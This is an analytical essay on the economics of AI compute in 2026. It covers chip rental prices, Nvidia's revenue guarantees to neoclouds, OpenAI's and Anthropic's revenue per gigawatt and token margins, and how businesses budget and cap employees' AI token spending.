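Companies that profit from high rents reported the increases for the two older chips. Kress gave the figures for January to May, and CoreWeave's managers gave the later ones on a call with investors. If both apply to the whole market, renting an H100 cost 56% to 80% more in the autumn than in January. Intrator said in August that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago, so they had been cheaper in between. A neocloud that had to find a new tenant during those cheaper years would have had a much harder time paying its lenders.

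A shortage raises all rents, so comparing the increases for old and new chips is more useful. CoreWeave's managers said prices across all its products rose by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, or 37% in total. The 30% to 50% increase for older chips is about the same, so they kept pace with the rest of the fleet, although they would normally be expected to fall behind.

This is good evidence that a six-year-old chip can still do work people will pay for, but once Vera Rubin machines are plentiful, customers may want the old ones only at a large discount. We can use the loan on the $100 machine to estimate roughly how large a discount the neocloud could survive. If it borrowed at 8% and its customer leaves after three years, it owes the lenders $18.56 in the fourth year and spends $4 on power and staff, so it needs a new tenant at $22.56 or more. Rent can therefore fall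 by a quarter before the machine stops covering its loan payments. If the customer leaves after one year, rent can fall by only 16%, because the neocloud owes more interest in the second year than in the fourth.

The claim that chips are fungible has held up well for individual customers, and CoreWeave has been filling capacity on short contracts at high prices. But a large lab cutting back is a greater risk to lenders, because it would probably leave several clouds with idle machines and looking for new customers at the same time. The clouds could still move chips between customers as easily as before, but at much lower rental prices.

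### Nvidia's guaranteed minimum

Kress said that lenders typically want one customer to commit to a site's entire capacity for years before they will finance the site on its own. Such a customer can bargain for a low price. A neocloud that rents to many smaller customers may earn more, but it has no long contract to show a bank. In August 2026 Nvidia introduced a scheme for neoclouds with many smaller customers. Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of the site, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum income. Banks and other lenders lend against that minimum, and Nvidia receives a share of the rent above it.

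Kress gave neither the size of the floor nor Nvidia's share, so the numbers in this example are invented. A neocloud builds a $900 million site and pays $600 million of that to Nvidia for equipment. It borrows $600 million and owes the lenders $150 million a year for five years. Power and staff cost $30 million a year. Nvidia guarantees $180 million of income a year, just enough to cover the debt payments and running costs, and takes 20% of any rent above that. For simplicity, Nvidia makes up any shortfall in cash and doesn't use the machines itself.

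| Millions of dollars | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Rent from customers | 300 | 100 |
| Payment from Nvidia | 0 | 80 |
| Nvidia's share of rent above the floor | −24 | 0 |
| Power and staff | −30 | −30 |
| Payments to lenders | −150 | −150 |
| Left for the neocloud | 96 | 0 |

Without the guarantee, the neocloud would keep $120 million in the good year, but in the bad year it would be $80 million short and might default. It probably couldn't have borrowed the money at all. With the guarantee, the lenders receive the same $150 million in both years. When the floor covers the whole loan payment, as it does here, lenders have much less reason to worry about whether the site will find tenants. Kress, however, stressed that Nvidia is "not making loans" and that independent lenders judge every deal on its merits.

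Nvidia's payment in the bad year would also make up 44% of the site's income. If the neocloud counted the payment as revenue, its compute would still appear to be earning money, although nearly half came from the company that sold it the chips.

Kress said that under this model "we get paid twice", once for the hardware and again through the share of rent. In the example, the hardware brings in $600 million, including about $432 million in gross profit at the 72% margin Nvidia expects for the following fiscal year. The rent share brings in $24 million in a good year, or $120 million over five good years. But one bad year costs Nvidia more than it earns from three good ones, so the rent share covers the cost of the guarantee only if fewer than about one year in four is bad. Five bad years would cost $400 million, nearly all the gross profit on the sale.

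The scheme can still make sense for Nvidia if it would not otherwise have sold chips for the site. A single failed neocloud would cost Nvidia little, and Nvidia could help find new tenants. But failures are likely to come together, because weaker demand for compute would lower rents at most sites at once. Nvidia would then owe money on many guarantees just as neoclouds stopped ordering new machines.

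## OpenAI and Anthropic: selling tokens

OpenAI and Anthropic pay much of the rent that clouds and neoclouds collect, and they have to earn it back by selling tokens. Huang said in February 2026 that the more compute they could bring online, the faster their revenues would grow. Both companies have since grown greatly, but OpenAI still spends about two dollars for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic roughly breaks even.

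### Ten billion dollars per gigawatt

Five weeks before Huang's February call, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, compared the company's compute with its revenue in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). The first two columns of figures below are hers, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI achieved record revenue thanks to tripled computing capacity, says CFO* (2026).

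| Year | Data center capacity | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar wrote that revenue had "followed the same curve" as compute, and that with more compute OpenAI would have won customers and revenue faster.

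Compute and revenue match impressively, but three pairs of figures can't show which drives the other. Compute may have brought in revenue because customers were waiting for it, as Friar believes. Revenue can also lead a company to buy compute. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI ties its data center investments to growth milestones, and a company that orders chips in proportion to its sales would produce the same table even if it had bought more chips than it needed. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google, one of Anthropic's suppliers, can similarly make $30 billion of its funding for the company depend on revenue targets.

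A better model could also raise both figures at once, since it attracts customers and makes investors more willing to pay for the next data center. Compute is only one part of the circle Friar describes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), where better models lead to better products, better products bring more demand and usage, and these help OpenAI improve the whole system.

The steady $10 billion is also a little odd. Kress had told investors that Nvidia's latest systems produced ten times as many tokens per watt as Hopper. Even if only some of OpenAI's machines were new, a gigawatt should have produced many more tokens at the end of 2025 than two years earlier, yet it brought in about the same revenue. OpenAI must have passed most of the gain on to users through lower prices and free service, or used it for longer answers and more training.

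The best evidence would come from periods when compute and sales diverged. Friar admits that this happens: "At times, capacity leads usage. At other times, usage leads capacity." When capacity leads, some of OpenAI's compute is not yet generating revenue.

### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the September quarter, up nearly half from about $6.7 billion in the June quarter, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) explains that this figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

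OpenAI's adjusted costs (revenue plus the adjusted loss) rose 24%, from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Compute is probably the largest of these costs, so OpenAI almost certainly spent more on it. But revenue grew twice as fast as costs, which extra compute alone can't easily explain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the revenue growth to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and AI agents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's business sales had doubled in the quarter and now made up more than half of revenue, so they provided about three-quarters of the growth.

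Then growth stopped, at least for a while. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). That was 20% less than OpenAI had hoped for, which implies a target of around $62 billion. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2, and customers who had not increased their spending.

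OpenAI replied by pointing to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. In *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, Landymore (2026) quotes a spokesman who said that advertising was "scaling rapidly", and reports that in August it was on track to bring in $1 billion a year. Doubling that would raise OpenAI's revenue by only about 2%.

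Whether OpenAI's compute grew in October and November matters a great deal for Huang's claim. Flat revenue is what we would expect from Friar's table if compute didn't grow, but if it did, the new compute brought in no additional revenue, at least at first. At $10.5 billion per gigawatt, revenue of $50 billion would correspond to about 4.8 gigawatts, and any capacity beyond that would lower the average revenue per gigawatt. It seems more likely that compute grew, because OpenAI's costs had been rising and its suppliers were adding capacity as fast as they could, but neither fact proves it.

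The insiders' explanation is a problem for Huang in both cases. A lab that turns customers away for lack of chips can sell more as soon as it gets more chips. But if OpenAI's customers didn't want to spend more, OpenAI had lost the unmet demand that the claim requires, in the same months that rents for Blackwell chips were rising steeply. Two months is a short time, though, and a better model could restart growth. Annualized revenue is also partly a projection, because OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with an estimate of how much customers will use its products over a year.

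### Anthropic's three quarters

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added results for the September quarter in an amendment a week later. The revenue and profit figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and from *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's nine-month total and its ratio of revenue to compute.

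| 2026 | March quarter | June quarter | September quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Extra revenue per extra dollar of compute since the previous quarter | | $3.15 | $1.25 |
| Operating profit | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

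These results are the best evidence that compute can become revenue at a frontier lab. In 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). Over the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash.

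But compute doesn't explain most of the improvement. Anthropic's revenue over those nine months was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its compute expense was only 4.3 times as high. Each dollar spent on compute brought in $1.77, up from 58 cents. Anthropic was selling better models and a popular coding tool, so customers paid far more for the output of the same amount of compute. At OpenAI, by contrast, revenue and capacity had grown at nearly the same rate.

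In the September quarter the relationship reversed. Anthropic's compute expense rose by 78% and its revenue by 47%, so an extra dollar of compute came with only $1.25 of extra revenue, compared with $3.15 in the previous quarter. Part of the reason was the price of compute. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of it, about half the total, on short-term commitments, which according to the filing cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost 50% more, for example, the same capacity on long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.1 billion. (The quarter's loss also includes a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which used no cash.)

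Anthropic's customers were also paying less per token. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million from the June quarter to the September quarter. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic also struggled for a while with the practical quality of its models compared with its competitors', while OpenAI's new model, Astra, impressed people. Some of the added compute may still bring in revenue later, if Anthropic used it to train a model that brings customers back.

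Anthropic's purchases suggest that it was short of compute. A company with chips to spare would have no reason to rent $5 billion worth at a premium when cheaper capacity was on its way. Forlini (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's success depends on access to compute. But a lab can be short of compute for training while having plenty for its customers, so the premium doesn't prove that Anthropic was turning sales away.

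The headline losses are misleading. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, including $94 billion from an accounting adjustment. Investors held notes convertible into Anthropic shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no money. The operating result is a much better guide to whether selling tokens is profitable.

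### Compute without Nvidia

Much of the compute behind Anthropic's revenue doesn't come from Nvidia. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's own AI chips as well as on Nvidia's GPUs. It has commitments to Google's cloud and a separate agreement to lease Google chips through Broadcom, which helps Google make them. Huang's claim can therefore be true of compute in general even when the money spent on that compute doesn't go to Nvidia.

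Broadcom, like Nvidia, helps a customer pay for chips. Rijo reports $42 billion of Broadcom notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent and carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of requiring cash payments. If Anthropic owed the full $42 billion for five years, the debt would grow to about $65 billion. Anthropic could use the chips immediately but would eventually have to pay for them out of revenue it hadn't earned yet.

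Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so the cost reduces its profit as the compute is used. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft can spread a chip's cost over five or six years. Anthropic's operating profit depends much less on estimates of how long chips will last, so it is a clearer test of whether compute is profitable.

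### Counting a partner's sales

Comparing the two labs is harder because they count revenue differently. Both sell some tokens through cloud companies, which collect the customer's money and keep a share. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue (gross reporting), while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of these channels (net reporting), as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains.

Suppose a bank spends $100 on tokens through a cloud company, which keeps $25. The lab spends $60 on compute and staff.

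| | Counted in full (gross) | Own share only (net) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
| Cloud company's share | $25 | Not counted |
| Compute and staff | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $15 | $15 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 15% | 20% |

The lab makes the same $15 either way, but gross reporting makes it look larger and less profitable per dollar of revenue. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned in June 2026 that Anthropic's headline revenue looks inflated compared with that of companies that report net.

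According to Axios, the $70 billion once reported for OpenAI's annualized revenue counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does, while the later figure of about $50 billion did not. If both figures are right, cloud partners keep about $20 billion of the $70 billion, or about 29%.

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $80 billion at the end of October. That is 60% more than OpenAI's if the OpenAI figure is $50 billion, but only 14% more if it is $70 billion. Comparing revenue for the September quarter, $17.0 billion for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI, is misleading for the same reason. Growth rates are less distorted, as long as partners' share of sales stays about the same, and they were almost identical that quarter, at 47% for Anthropic and nearly 50% for OpenAI.

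### What each lab earns from a gigawatt

The accounting also affects revenue per gigawatt. In September, 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that Anthropic would have $45 billion in revenue in 2026, or $22.5 billion per gigawatt. It assumed that the company would have an average of two gigawatts, keep them 60% busy, and sell half of the resulting tokens to customers at an average of $1.75 per million across all token types. Anthropic now looks likely to exceed $50 billion, so if 22V is right about capacity, the figure is at least $25 billion per gigawatt. Subtracting 29% for partners, as at OpenAI, leaves about $18 billion.

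Even this lower estimate is well above the $10.5 billion that OpenAI earned per gigawatt at the end of 2025. The two figures are for different years, and 22V assumed the two gigawatts, so the exact ratio means little. But Anthropic probably does earn more per gigawatt, because 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, whereas OpenAI serves a huge number of people for free.

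22V's assumptions also require each megawatt to process about 1.4 million tokens per second. CoreWeave's early test of Vera Rubin, with eight input tokens for each output token, implies about 870,000. Anthropic could exceed that by generating each response more slowly, or because its agents reread the same text many times, which takes much less computing than reading new text. Otherwise, it would need more than two gigawatts to reach $45 billion.

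OpenAI's $10.5 billion per gigawatt was barely enough to pay for the compute. Under the cost assumptions in the one-gigawatt example, a site with $25 billion of Blackwell equipment costs its owner about $9.7 billion a year. Even if OpenAI had paid only that much, leaving the owner no profit, it would have had less than $1 billion per gigawatt left for salaries and everything else.

22V expects Anthropic's revenue per gigawatt to keep rising. In its scenario, the company has seven gigawatts and sells tokens at $1.00 per million, earning more than $200 billion a year. That is nearly $29 billion per gigawatt at a price 43% lower, so each gigawatt would have to produce about 2.2 times as many tokens. The re-analyzed CoreWeave results make such a gain plausible. Anthropic would also have to find buyers for almost eight times as many tokens as in 22V's estimate for 2026, and it is much harder to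 say whether it will.

### Profit on a token, with and without training

Huang called AI's tokens profitable without saying which costs he was counting. Anthropic's filing makes it possible to estimate how profitable its tokens were in the first half of 2026 with different costs included. Its compute cost $8.9 billion over those six months. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of that went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The table below uses exactly a third for serving, the upper limit of that estimate. It applies the resulting shares to 22V's price of $1.75 per million tokens, although some of Anthropic's revenue comes from subscriptions.

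| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Share of revenue | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100% | $1.75 |
| Compute for serving customers | 18% | $0.32 |
| **Left before training** | **82%** | **$1.43** |
| Research, training and other compute | 37% | $0.64 |
| **Left after all compute** | **45%** | **$0.79** |
| Staff, partners' share and all other costs | 49% | $0.86 |
| **Operating result** | **−4%** | **−$0.07** |

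So Huang's claim holds for Anthropic's tokens if training costs are excluded. When a customer buys another million tokens at the usual price, Anthropic takes in several times what it spends on running the chips to produce them.

When the table includes training, revenue still exceeds compute costs, but not by enough to cover everything else. In the September quarter, Anthropic's operating loss was 3% of revenue; without the donation charge, it would have made a profit of about 8%. Token sales therefore nearly covered all of the company's costs, even as its revenue was growing by half in three months.

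OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, or $2.60 for each dollar of revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. By the September quarter of 2026, adjusted costs had dropped to $2.09 for each dollar of revenue.

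OpenAI may still have made a profit before training. Its revenue would have covered the cost of serving users if that cost was less than $10 billion, or 48% of its $20.9 billion in adjusted costs that quarter. At Anthropic, compute for serving customers was only about 18% of total costs in the first half of the year. OpenAI could have spent twice that share on serving users and still made a profit before training.

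But OpenAI also has to serve a large number of free users, a cost that matters less to Anthropic. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and somewhat more than 100 million people pay OpenAI, so roughly nine out of ten users pay nothing. The $1 billion a year from advertising comes to only about a dollar for each of these 900 million people, and serving them takes the same chips as serving paying users. Some of them will eventually subscribe, and others may become worth more to advertisers, but for now most of the compute OpenAI uses for them is closer to a marketing expense than to revenue.

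Subscriptions create a milder version of the same problem. A $20-a-month subscriber pays the same whether they send five requests or five hundred, so each extra answer costs the lab money and brings in nothing until they reach a limit and buy more. Subscriptions provided 21% of Anthropic's revenue over the nine months. More compute increases that revenue only if it attracts new subscribers or leads existing ones to upgrade.

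### Does training count?

Defenders of the labs can argue that annual accounts are unfair to a growing company, because they set the income from last year's model against the much larger cost of training next year's. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion training its first model, and each model sells for one year and costs a quarter of its revenue to run.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
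| Revenue from last year's model | 0 | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| Cost of running it | 0 | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Cost of training next year's model | $1 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| Profit for the year | −$1 billion | −$1 billion | −$4 billion |

The lab loses money every year, and it loses the most in the third. Yet the first model earned $2 billion over its life after training costs, and the second earned $8 billion. If the lab kept its training budget at $16 billion and its third model did as well as the first two, the lab would make a large profit in the fourth year.

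The argument works only if each new model brings in much more revenue than the last. If the third model sells no better than the second, it brings in $16 billion again but costs $4 billion to run and $16 billion to train, so the lab loses $4 billion on it. GPT-6.2 looks like a real example of a model that fell short of its expected growth, although its full cost isn't clear and it may sell better with time.

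Cutting back on training would help a lab only briefly, too. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and shift work between them when a new release changes which is better. A lab that stopped training would sell very profitable tokens for some months, but would then steadily lose customers. The cost of replacing a model is therefore much like depreciation on a chip, though a chip usually lasts longer. Training that keeps a lab level with its competitors should count as a cost of the tokens it sells now, and only training that makes the business larger should count as an investment. Outsiders can't separate the two precisely, and the labs may not be able to either.

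### Paying for the next year's compute

Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, and about half of that before 2031. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from 30 September 2026, almost 1.8 times its annualized compute spending in the September quarter. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute, it would need about $120 billion of revenue in those 12 months, about 50% more than its annualized revenue in October.

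It might manage that. Annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, by Sacra's estimate, and much of the new capacity should be cheaper than what it replaces. Nolan reports that Anthropic wants to replace short-term compute with its own dedicated infrastructure, which it calls Anthropic Direct. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before the money from the listing, so it could pay the next year's bills even if its sales fell sharply.

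OpenAI has less financial leeway. In the autumn it was trying to raise money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had put off its own listing until 2027. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. If OpenAI used cash as fast as it recorded adjusted losses, $20 billion would last less than six months, though an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. Nvidia, which has invested in both labs, also guarantees some of the capacity that OpenAI will use.

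Neither lab can rely on its current customers for future revenue the way its suppliers can rely on it. At the end of September, Anthropic had signed contracts for $13.8 billion in future revenue, less than its revenue for a single quarter. Almost all of the $895.4 billion will have to come from investors or from selling tokens that nobody has yet agreed to buy.

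## Businesses that buy the tokens

Investors and lenders expect their money back, so in the long run the labs' customers have to pay for the chips. They will pay only if Huang is right that tokens are "productive", or worth more to a business than they cost. By the autumn of 2026 many large companies had bought enough tokens to form an opinion, and a good number had limited how much their staff could spend on them.

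### Why agents use so many tokens

Huang estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times the compute of a person using a model directly. On the August call, he said this was because agents reason and plan before they act, then use tools over many turns, and because models are larger than ever. A year earlier, according to Converge Digest, Nvidia's figure was 100 to 1,000 times, but that was relative to the compute earlier models needed.

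Most of the increase comes from rereading. Each time a coding agent opens a file, changes it or runs a test, it calls the model again. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software sends it the whole history every time. Suppose each of 30 calls adds 2,000 tokens. The history ends up 60,000 tokens long, but the model has read 930,000 tokens in total (2,000 in the first call, 4,000 in the second, and so on). Doubling the number of calls would almost quadruple the total.

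The largest independent measurement is in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), by Bai, Zhemin Huang and colleagues. They had eight leading models, all since superseded, work on 500 real software problems, four times each. Fixing a problem took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. That doesn't mean 1,200 times the compute, because most of those tokens were history the model had already read, and operators can store the results of that reading and reuse them with little computation. A chat also does less of the work, because the person still has to make the repair.

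Other measurements are much lower. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), small models working as agents used roughly four to five times as much energy per solved task as a single call to the same model. On school math problems, the agent solved slightly fewer than the single call did, 45 out of 50 against 48. The number of turns explains much of the spread. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that on one set of tasks, Google's open model Gemma averaged 18 turns when it reasoned before acting and 109 when it didn't. If each turn took as much compute as one chat answer, those averages would almost match Huang's range.

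His estimate is therefore plausible for long tasks and too high for short ones. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that no standard test of agents' energy use exists, so nobody can check the estimate properly yet. If a chat answer costs 2 cents, an agent's task would cost between 30 cents and $2 at Huang's multiples, which is still cheap if it saves somebody an hour.

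But a larger bill doesn't necessarily mean more work done. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept opening and editing the same files. A lab that charges by the token earns as much from a token spent on this repetition as from a useful one, and the customer pays even if the agent fails.

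### What Uber and Nvidia gained

Few companies have said both what they spend on AI and what they get from it, but Uber has said more than most. It gave its engineers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in December 2025 and ranked them on leaderboards by how much AI they used. It then spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. Tech Brew reports that 95% of Uber's engineers were using AI tools every month and that these tools produced about 70% of the code they committed.

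In May, however, Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was "very hard to draw a line" from such figures to, say, 25% more useful features for customers, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. His doubt matters more than the 70%, because code is only a means of producing something customers want. It doesn't prove that Uber gained nothing, though, because features take months to reach customers and software that is easier to maintain wouldn't count as a feature.

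Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Fortune (2026). In August its technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, wrote that four times as many employees were using frontier AI tools and that costs had fallen. He credited better caching, different default models and letting engineers see what they were spending. He also said Uber hadn't restricted access, which seems to conflict with the cap. Rogelberg notes that he didn't say whether Uber was using more or less computing in total, so he may have meant only that the cost per token had fallen.

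Nvidia is an unusual buyer because it also sells the chips. Kress told investors in August that operating expenses would grow by a little over 50% in the fiscal year, partly because staff were using AI tools more. She said the tools had already made engineers more productive, but not by how much. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the quarter's increase in expenses to compute infrastructure and pay.

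| Nvidia, October quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $115.8 billion | +103% |
| Operating expenses | $5.8 billion | $9.2 billion | +57% |
| Expenses as a share of revenue | 10.2% | 7.9% | |

The figures in the table come from Nvidia's November release. The improvement could be due to more productive engineers or to a chip shortage in which Nvidia sells far more chips from designs it has already paid for. The shortage probably accounts for most of it.

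In March 2026 Huang said he would be "alarmed" if an Nvidia engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens, according to Tom's Hardware. If 20,000 of Nvidia's roughly 40,000 employees each used that much, the company would spend $5 billion a year on tokens, or about 14% of its current operating expenses. Nvidia makes an operating profit of $77.5 billion a quarter, so it can afford that without knowing exactly what it gets in return, but most businesses can't.

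### How much the tokens have to save

Huang's engineer would have to produce 50% more for the company to break even. Ordinary budgets require a much smaller increase. The table assumes an employee who costs the company $200,000 a year and values any extra work at what the company pays for it. The Salesforce figures come from Business of GTM's *Salesforce Memo Sets AI Token Budgets of $100 to $1,000* (2026), the Apple figures from Blake's *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (2026), and the Ramp average from Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026).

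| | Limit or spending per employee | Per year | Extra work needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, sales and service staff | $100 to $1,000 a month | $1,200 to $12,000 | 0.6% to 6% |
| Uber | $1,500 a month | $18,000 | 9% |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day, cut from $300 | $50,000 | 25% |
| Heaviest spenders in Ramp's data | $7,500 a month | $90,000 | 45% |

The first three rows are maximums, and many employees will spend less. A Salesforce pilot team stayed under its budget. Productivity gains of 5% or 10% seem easily achievable for people who write software, but they would be hard to detect from outside the company. If engineers account for a fifth of a company's costs and become 9% more productive, the company saves less than 2% of its costs, before it pays for the tokens.

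So it isn't surprising that broad measures show little gain from AI. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned in July that productivity gains from AI were still years away. Rogelberg reports that profit margins at the seven largest US technology companies rose from 15% to 25% between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the rest of the S&P 500 grew by only 10%. That would fit with compute being revenue for its sellers and a cost for everyone else, but many other things affect margins, and most companies spent very little on AI for much of that period. When competitors all use AI, they may also pass the savings on to customers, so that customers benefit but margins don't rise.

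Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, compared spending and output more directly. It found that in 2025, companies that spent a little more on tokens got a little more code. In the first half of 2026, as teams moved to agents that run for long periods, spending rose sharply and output didn't keep up. By March, some users were spending more on tokens in a month than a junior developer earns. Jellyfish profits from managers' worries about such bills, and it measures the amount of code, not its value. Still, its result agrees with Macdonald's remark and with the experiments by Bai and colleagues.

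The best evidence that businesses do find tokens useful is that they keep buying more, since companies don't usually increase their spending sharply on something useless. The consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, Rogelberg reports, so spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level.

But some of that use was artificial. Amazon ran a leaderboard like Uber's and scrapped it after finding that employees were running up compute use to climb the ranking, according to 张 in *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*. Meta counted AI use in performance reviews. Huang offered rapid adoption as evidence that AI is useful, but employees will also adopt a tool because their managers rank them on using it.

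The caps are better evidence of what managers think, because managers set them after seeing the bills. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta, Uber and AT&T among the companies that introduced caps, and *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026) adds Apple. None of the four stopped using AI. An employer that allows $18,000 a year per person presumably believes that most of those tokens are worth buying and that the next few thousand dollars' worth are not. That is a problem for Huang, whose argument for more compute depends on the additional tokens being worth buying.

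Databricks, a data software company, sets no limit on its engineers' token use. According to a leaked memo described in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026), Accenture pays for $29 of Claude per person a month from a central budget and charges anything above that to a project. Accenture denied that the $29 was a firm limit. Charging projects seems more sensible than a flat cap, since someone has to decide whether a particular piece of work justifies the cost.

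### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

Company accounts from early 2026 also describe models that newer ones have since overtaken. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents produced work at least as good as a professional's on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

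For example, a company might have 100 projects for which a freelancer charges $500 each. It first tries an agent on each project, spending $20 on tokens and $50 on a person to check the result. If the result isn't good enough, it hires the freelancer.

| Agent's success rate | Tokens and checking | Freelancers for the failures | Total | Saved, compared with $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $7,000 | $48,750 | $55,750 | −$5,750 |
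| 21% | $7,000 | $39,500 | $46,500 | $3,500 |
| 41.3% | $7,000 | $29,350 | $36,350 | $13,650 |

The agent pays for itself once it succeeds 14% of the time. In 2025 the company would have lost money even if the tokens had been free. With the 2026 model, it could pay almost eight times as much for tokens before going straight to the freelancers became the better choice. This is the strongest support for Huang's use of the word "productive", and it also supports Kress's argument that compute leads to revenue by making models more intelligent.

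The cost of checking the agent's work matters more than the price of tokens. If an expert needed $250 worth of time to judge each project, the agent would have to succeed 54% of the time, and even Fable 5.2 would fall short. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over to an agent than most office work, because the client has already written down what they want, while an employee's work often depends on unwritten knowledge.

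### The same work for less

A business can spend less on tokens without doing less work, either by using the same model more carefully or by choosing a different one. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that describing a coding task well can substantially reduce the tokens an agent needs, at least for some tasks. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5 on the same problems. Work reviewed in *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) argues that small models are good enough for most of what agents do.

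Open models put more pressure on prices. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026. It passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If Opus costs $1 a task, a buyer with 100 tasks has three choices.

| | Tasks solved | Token bill | Paid for Opus |
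|---|---|---|---|
| Opus for everything | 85 | $100 | $100 |
| Ergo for everything | 65 | $10 | $0 |
| Ergo first, then Opus for the failures | 85 | $45 | $35 |

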